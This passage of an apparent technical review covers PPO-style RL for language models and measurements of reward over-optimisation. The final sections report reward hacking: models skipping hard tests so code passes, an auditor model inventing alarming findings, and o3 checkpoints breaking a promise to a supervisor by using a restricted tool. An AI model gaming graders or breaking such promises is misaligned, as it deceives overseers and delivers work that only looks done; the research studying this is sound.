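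The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Replacing DAPO's clipped loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling substantially, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three ways of scaling the advantages, including those of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, gave similar results. Generating text continuously instead of in separate batches made training faster but left the ceiling about the same.

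This is evidence against PPO's usual token-by-token clip. But some of the damage may come from phantom clipping, since rounding errors cannot remove a token's gradient under CISPO. The large benefit of a more precise last layer is consistent with that explanation.

The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines CISPO with the more precise last layer and several other existing techniques. One run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, and its results closely followed the curve fitted to the first half of the run. This is reassuring about CISPO's stability, because training with CISPO had collapsed in a small test reported with DPPO, a competing method.

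Model size mattered more than any of these choices. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

ScaleRL does not show whether a value model is worth having, because every method Khatri and colleagues tried for computing advantages begins by subtracting the average score of a prompt's responses. The rewards came from checkable answers, so the study also doesn't show which loss is best when the rewards come from a model trained on human judgments.

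### What developers use now

Among developers that publish their methods, the full version of PPO is no longer the default for reasoning. Khatri and colleagues treat GRPO as DeepSeek's recipe and CISPO as MiniMax's. Their starting point, GRPO without a reference penalty, follows the training reports for MiniMax-M1 and Mistral's Magistral. They describe DAPO's wider clipping range as a common default. ByteDance's VAPO shows that methods with a value model can still be competitive, though VAPO needed several fixes.

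The clip has lasted better. DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Ling-2.6 still clip their probability ratios, so all three use PPO in the narrow sense, though MiniMax-M1 does not.

There is less evidence on current practice in training on human preferences. Ivison and colleagues described PPO and DPO as the two most popular algorithms in 2024, and we can't infer from the results for reasoning models which has become more popular since.

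The clearest statements about closed models concern older systems. OpenAI documented its use of PPO for InstructGPT, and Anthropic did so for its 2022 assistant. Xu and colleagues also say that ChatGPT and the first Claude were trained with PPO. For later models, Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Those figures do not identify the algorithm, so they cannot show whether the companies still use PPO in either sense.

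## Reward over-optimisation: what the measurements show

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The optimiser works well but its target is wrong, whereas in unstable training the optimiser fails and the score itself usually drops. Researchers call the score being optimised the proxy reward, and the score that stands for what they want the gold reward.

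Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 89% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a fluent but false one 1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these answers are 0, 2 and 4. The gold rewards are the same for the first two but −2 for the false answer. The table uses the exact formula for the best policy under the reference penalty, so none of the fall in gold reward comes from poor optimisation.

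| Penalty coefficient | KL from the reference (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.61 | 3.60 | −1.35 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly makes the good answer more likely. Stronger optimisation favours the false answer, which has the highest proxy score. The proxy reward rises steadily throughout, so measuring over-optimisation requires a second judge that is not used in training.

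### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers as the second judge. They trained summarisers with PPO at a range of penalty strengths, so the policies ended up at different distances from the reference model, one of them about 250 nats away. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labelers' preference for them fell while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preference. This test used an earlier reward model than the one behind the paper's main results, so it doesn't show that the final summarisers were over-optimised.

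Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they optimised ROUGE than when they optimised a learned reward model. A proxy can also become less accurate simply because the text has changed, even when nobody is optimising it. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% on summaries from the PPO models, where the learned reward models matched them 62% of the time.

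### A reward model in place of people

Human comparisons are too expensive for measuring a whole curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model's score served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

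They then optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, mostly using a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. Most PPO runs had no reference penalty. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. They shifted all the rewards so that the initial policy scored 0, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1.

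One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge". With $n = 100$ it was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ the gold score for this prompt was back up to 0.55. Single prompts are noisy, so a clear trend appears only in averages over many of them.

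### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimised one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that depend on the proxy, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. In both curves, $\alpha$ produces the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline.

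The researchers found the formulas by trial and error instead of deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite at zero. Alternatives without this defect extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

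The peak of the PPO curve is where its slope is zero:

$$R_{\text{RL}}'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$ into the formula gives a gold reward of $\beta d^*$ at the peak.

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when $d^* = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$, or about 106 nats. It falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta} \approx 28$, or about 786 nats. The next table keeps $\alpha$ at 1 and varies $\beta$.

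| $\beta$ | $d$ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.0 |

The peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta$, so a KL divergence that is safe for one reward model may be far too high for another. Missing the peak slightly loses little gold reward, though. At $c$ times the peak distance, the gold reward is $c\,(1 - \log c)$ times its maximum for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence ($c = 0.71$) therefore loses only about 5% of the maximum gold reward, and going to twice the peak's KL divergence loses about 8%.

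### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from $n$ alone. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let $u$ be a response's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Under the initial policy, $u$ is uniform. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, provided that no two responses tie, so

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

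The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the initial policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ this is $6.91 - 1.00 \approx 5.9$ nats, and for $n = 60{,}000$ it is only about 10 nats. PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n sampling searches close to the initial policy, so its divergence grows roughly with $\log n$. Each PPO update starts from the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

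Some of the KL divergence that PPO produces is unrelated to reward. If the initial policy opens half its responses with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", a policy that always opens with "Sure" has diverged from it by 0.69 nats, even if neither reward depends on the opening. But a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence.

In a simplified model, best-of-n sampling by the gold reward gains nearly as much as any policy can at the same distance from the initial one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy within $K$ nats of the initial one can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Picking the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy about 5.9 nats and gains about $3.24\,\sigma$,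 while the limit at that distance is $3.44\,\sigma$.

PPO and best-of-n sampling can't be ranked by their gold rewards at equal KL divergence. They look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward. PPO starts with a larger gap between the two rewards than best-of-n sampling does, but reaches a higher peak gold reward.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. With PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A lower $\beta$ raises the peak and moves it further out, as in the table above. With best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

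More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a test loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The researchers warn that the threshold may be specific to their set-up, because some of their other results suggested that larger models need less data to do better than chance.

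Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though this finding rests on only two sizes. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

### The reference penalty acted like early stopping

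Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient of the reference penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have done, but did not steer training towards better responses.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold, so the researchers left it out of their other PPO runs. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, although training may need more steps to reach that divergence.

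*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also found that the penalty gives limited protection. Across the penalty coefficients tested, the gold reward improved consistently only near the initial policy. The paper's own method, which restricts the policy to responses like those in the reward model's training data, avoided over-optimisation at larger distances. Distance from the initial policy therefore seems to be only a rough guide to where a reward model is reliable.

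Gao and colleagues note that PPO's restraint on each update makes the policy drift from its starting point much more slowly. This restraint also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

### The same pattern in DPO and its relatives

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference of log ratios. The study used each method, with seven penalty coefficients, to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

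With all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. More training moved the policy further from the reference model and made its summaries worse. IPO was the least prone to this decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO curve to these results, using the win rate judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall, but not which formula is right.

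Under DPO, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was much more robust. DPO uses the same network as the policy and as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in the PPO experiments too. This may explain why policy size mattered under DPO but hardly mattered under PPO.

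### Later measurements

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the PPO experiment with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had 70 and 160 million, and the policy had 410 million. They used a very weak reference penalty and ran most set-ups with eight random seeds. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward collapsed and became negative.

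The researchers then ran three more rounds. In each, the gold model labelled fresh responses from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. Over-optimisation shrank most when they trained each proxy on all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model. Even then, some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round, and most set-ups gained little after the third. When they instead continued training from an over-optimised policy, its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds.

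Gao and colleagues predicted that repeated rounds would help. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, their PPO formula gives an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. The logarithm implies diminishing returns, which Wolf and colleagues also found. However, Wolf's best set-up restarts the policy each round, so the distances don't accumulate as the formula assumes.

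Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of data more precisely. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold reward rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

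For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the other formula ($R^2 = 0.990$, against 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The theory also suggests that the amount of KL divergence worth allowing grows only with $\log M$. The experiments did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, so it is not yet known whether the rule holds for PPO.

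*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested reward models that read two stories and write which is better. Some reasoned in text first, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning models agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But when the reward models supplied the preferences for online DPO, which repeatedly trains on the policy's latest responses, policies trained with the verdict-only models reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight settings.

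The two kinds of judge also differed in how the researchers had trained them, so reasoning itself may not be to blame. The result still shows that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a reward model survives optimisation. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. (The ratings use the Elo scale.)

Larger policies peaked earlier under the reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. This conflicts less with the earlier PPO result than it appears to, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and the earlier study measured KL divergence. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, reducing the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 roughly tripled the peak gold rating. A strong penalty can therefore lose more quality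 than it protects if training stops before over-optimisation begins.

### What a gold reward model cannot show

In these experiments, "true quality" means the score from another model, the gold reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. For example, labelers may pick a response that only appears to be right. A gold model trained on such choices will reward the same appearance, so a policy that learns to mislead people can seem to improve on both the proxy and gold scores.

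The proxy and the gold model may also share flaws. In the 2022 experiments both were GPT-3 models, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. If both score long answers too highly, the measured gap between them will not include that error. Real over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than the curves suggest.

Random disagreement between people seems a smaller problem than errors they share, because only the random disagreement averages out with enough data. Stiennon and colleagues found that even researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, whereas the gold model in the 2022 study never contradicted itself. But when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the gold reward followed much the same trend.

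Replacing the gold judge can change the conclusion. Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger model to compare the best policies from two of their settings. The policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to confirm the advantage measured with the gold judge.

Human ratings can also help to predict the start of the curve, where optimisation is still gentle. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. For small changes, they show that the gain in human ratings is approximately

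$$A\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}} + B\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

which has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with $A$ for $\alpha$ and $B$ for $-\beta$. Here $A$ depends on how closely the proxy tracks the ratings, and a negative $B$ means that the gain is already starting to level off. Estimates of $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the texts predicted the gain on the rest better than $A$ alone did.

Choi and colleagues checked this only up to 0.1 nats, about a thousandth of the distance to the peak in the illustrative PPO curve, and they make no claim about strong optimisation. The 2020 summarisation test used human judges at distances of hundreds of nats, but it covered a single task and an early reward model. The decline in human preference under PPO is therefore well documented in one case, but the formulas for its shape come from experiments in which models, rather than people, judged the outputs.

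## Why small steps do not prevent over-optimisation, and what helps

A trust region keeps the surrogate objective reliable, but it does not correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model scores fluent false answers too highly, a policy that gives more of them gets a higher expected score, so TRPO's guarantee can hold for an update that makes the answers worse.

Stability can add to the problem. A stable optimiser can keep raising the score until it exploits the reward model's mistakes, whereas an unstable one may collapse first, and developers would see the score drop. Lambert notes that researchers designed these losses for local optimisation but use them to make large overall changes.

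### How small steps add up

Close to the sampling policy, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, so it grows with the square of the distance moved. Suppose each update makes the same change $\Delta$, at a cost of $\delta$ nats, and $F$ stays roughly constant. After $n$ updates the divergence from the starting policy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(n\Delta)^{\top}F\,(n\Delta) = n^2\,\delta.$$

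A hundred updates of 0.001 nats each therefore leave the policy about 10 nats from where it started, not 0.1. This is exact for a normal distribution with a fixed spread, where each update moves the mean by 0.045 standard deviations and a hundred updates in the same direction move it by 4.5.

Exploiting an error in the reward model raises the reward in every batch, so the updates that exploit it tend to point in the same direction. The KL divergence from the initial model then grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, as Gao and colleagues saw in PPO runs without a reference penalty. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel and the total would be about 0.1 nats.

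In the three-answer example from the previous section, the proxy overrates a fluent false answer. Suppose an ideal trust-region method trains on this proxy, with exact natural gradients and a fixed KL limit per update. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. The policy therefore passes through the policies that are optimal under weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the reference policy.

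| Stage | KL from the reference (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Updates, limit 0.001 | Updates, limit 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest gold reward | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 14 | 140 |
| Gold reward back at its starting level | 0.91 | 1.68 | 0.18 | 26 | 260 |
| Mostly false answers | 3.61 | 3.60 | −1.35 | 57 | 570 |

Making the limit 100 times stricter makes training ten times as long, but the gold reward rises and falls exactly as before.

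### Why a limit on total distance can fail

The reference penalty does restrict total drift, so a strict enough penalty might seem to be the answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail when the reward has a heavy tail, which means that extremely high scores are rare but not rare enough. Formally, the distribution of a score $X$ is heavy-tailed if

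$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

so the probability of a high score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. The average score rises by at least about $c$, because a probability of $c/t$ multiplies scores of at least $t$. The KL divergence is at most about

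$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. The table shows the case $c = 10$ for a power-law tail, where $\Pr(X>t) = t^{-3}$, and an exponential tail, where $\Pr(X>t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, power-law tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
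|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by about 15 in every row of the power-law case and by about 10 in the exponential case. With the power-law tail, a policy can get this gain while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

The result carries over to language models because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the score depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in average quality. The score can then grow without limit while quality stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The formula for the best policy under the reference penalty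 also fails, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and it will probably never sample one that the reference model gives once in a billion attempts, unless easier steps lead to it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, so quality could still improve. They worry more about a fixed limit on KL divergence, like the target that Ziegler and colleagues used. Once the policy reaches the limit, it can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme and giving up some quality elsewhere.

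### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on the random strings, which were ambiguous.

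Random samples reveal little about extremes, so they also searched for strings that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best string scored 2.24, while the Llama model's text averaged 0.33, but the string's log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add about 13.4 nats to the KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, though a better search might find worse strings. Strictly speaking, no model that reads texts of limited length can have a heavy tail, because it has only finitely many inputs, so the practical question is whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

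Light-tailed reward-model errors guarantee that weakening the penalty keeps improving quality only if they are also independent of quality. Independence lets $e^{r/\beta}$ split into one factor for quality and another for error, so optimisation raises quality as if the error were absent. Real errors do not seem to be independent. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores excellent and terrible responses exactly but makes large random errors on those with quality between −1 and 1. Even though its errors average zero at every level of quality, almost all of the very highest scores go to mediocre responses, because only their scores can be greatly inflated by error.

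Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. If so, the heavy-tailed theorem describes a risk with future rewards rather than the cause of the decline in quality seen so far.

### Stopping at the right point

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means comparing checkpoints using human ratings and ending training when the ratings fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call it simple but expensive. If people prefer one checkpoint's responses over a baseline's in 60% of comparisons and a later checkpoint's in 55%, detecting the drop with confidence takes about 1,500 comparisons per checkpoint. A KL limit costs less, but the right limit varies greatly between reward models.

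Choosing when to stop also gets harder when the reward combines several scores, because each can stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz and colleagues studied this with GPT-2 models that wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the model's reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When PPO maximised either score alone, without a reference penalty, an average of other automatic quality measures rose until a turning point, which they call the proxy point, and then fell. Because the two scores are correlated, the best combination of them differed from the proxy points found separately.

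Their method turns the proxy points into constraints. In one version, PPO keeps the policy as close to the reference model as possible while requiring each score $v_i$ to reach its target $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) = \theta_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The program adjusts each score's weight during training. It raises the weight while the score is below its target and lowers the weight while the score is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved results on the evaluation measures, though no people judged the text.

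The method should help less when there is only one reward model. The policy closest to the reference model with a given average score has the same exponential form as the best policy under a reference penalty. In the three-answer example, a proxy-reward target of 0.89 gives exactly the policy with the highest gold reward, 0.33, but so does stopping after 14 updates. Constraining a single score is therefore a more convenient stopping rule, but it does not find better policies. The proxy point must also be known in advance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses a single-reward version as a baseline and finds the proxy point by checking an unpenalised PPO run against the gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a way to search for proxy points within a single run, but it still needs repeated measurements of true quality.

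### Several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Training can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models give a false answer scores of 4, 3 and −1, the lowest score is −1, so training does not reward the policy for that answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies the idea with a gold reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did.

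An ensemble works better when its members make different mistakes. If each of five models has an independent 20% chance of overrating a certain kind of false answer, the chance that all five do so is only 0.03%. But if labelers preferred those answers in the training comparisons, all five models will probably overrate them, and even the lowest score will be high. Ensembles can therefore reduce errors that come from limited data or random initial weights, but not errors that come from the labelers. They also multiply the compute needed for scoring.

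### A stricter measure of distance

KL divergence counts the logarithm of the probability ratio, so raising a response's probability a thousandfold costs only three times as much per use as raising it tenfold. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right].$$

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it to bound the loss from a flawed reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ be their standard deviations. Then

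$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The divergence in the theorem compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulation, the reward-hacking policy makes cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

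Maximising the right-hand side amounts to subtracting a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty's coefficient is $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the same coefficient. In the three-answer example, $\rho$ is 0.61 and the coefficient is 0.56.

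| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Guaranteed change in gold reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under a KL penalty of 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Best under a KL penalty of 1 | 0.91 | 6.6 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Best under a KL penalty of 0.5 | 3.61 | 67 | −1.82 | −1.53 |
| Best under the chi-squared penalty | 2.25 | 9.1 | 0.65 | 1.06 |

The chi-squared policy gives the good answer 81% of the time and the false one 19%. It does better because an answer's weight rises only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially with the score. The false answer's higher score therefore adds much less to its weight. The chi-squared penalty is also large for the heavy-tailed exploit. In the three power-law cases above, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 10 million to 1 billion, while the KL divergence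 goes to zero.

The guarantee is hard to use at the distances typical of RLHF. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}} - 1$, which is about 22,000 when the KL divergence is 10 nats. At that distance, the bound applied to whole responses guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than 65 standard deviations, even with a correlation of 0.9. Estimating the correlation also requires some measurements of the true reward, and a few responses with enormous probability ratios can dominate an estimate of the divergence.

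### Fresh labels during training

The remedies above do not change the reward model, but retraining it on new human comparisons collected while the policy trains can correct its errors. In the example, false answers make up only 1% of the reference model's responses, so few appear in the original comparisons. By the time the gold reward has fallen back to its starting level, they make up 25% of the policy's responses. New comparisons collected then would include many false answers, and the retrained reward model could learn to score them lower.

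Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy using labels collected during training (online) and another using only labels collected beforehand. People preferred the online policy 71% of the time. Most of the other remedies lack such a direct human comparison. The result does not separate the benefit of correcting exploits from that of training the reward model on more relevant text, but a developer would want both benefits.

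Repeated labelling also has limits. Wolf and colleagues found that some over-optimisation remained after four rounds, even though their labels came from a gold model and were correct by definition. Human labellers make mistakes, and new labels repeat the systematic ones. If labellers use copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected, more labels will train the reward model to score copying even higher.

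### Rewards that a program checks

Developers often drop the reference penalty when a program checks the answers, but the program checks only what its developers specified. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks difficult tests to be skipped so that its code can pass without working.

A reference penalty would do little to prevent this. Suppose the reference model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats undetected 1% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, whatever the value of $\beta$. As the penalty weakens, cheating rises to about 9% of responses. If the problem is harder and the model solves it honestly only 0.1% of the time, cheating rises to 91%. A penalty that lets the policy learn the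 honest solution also lets it learn the exploit, and exploits are most likely to outnumber honest solutions on the hardest problems.

Limiting the size of the reward rules out heavy tails, but it is not enough to prevent over-optimisation either. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it according to how worrying its findings were, then tried a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor exploited both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. A reward based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false alarms rare. The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much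 stronger model without this training.

### What reinforcement learning selects for

A model that has learned to skip tests may be following a narrow habit, or it may more generally work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. Højmark and colleagues call the second behaviour reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

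*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a test that separates the influence of the grader's preferences from that of the users' or developers' preferences. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users or developers who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then favours its grader's supposed preference more than the other copy does, that preference has influenced the model. Putting the information in documents instead of the prompt makes it less likely that the model will recognise a test.

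They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one evaluation, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents indicate that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents indicate that the grader rewards honesty |
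|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

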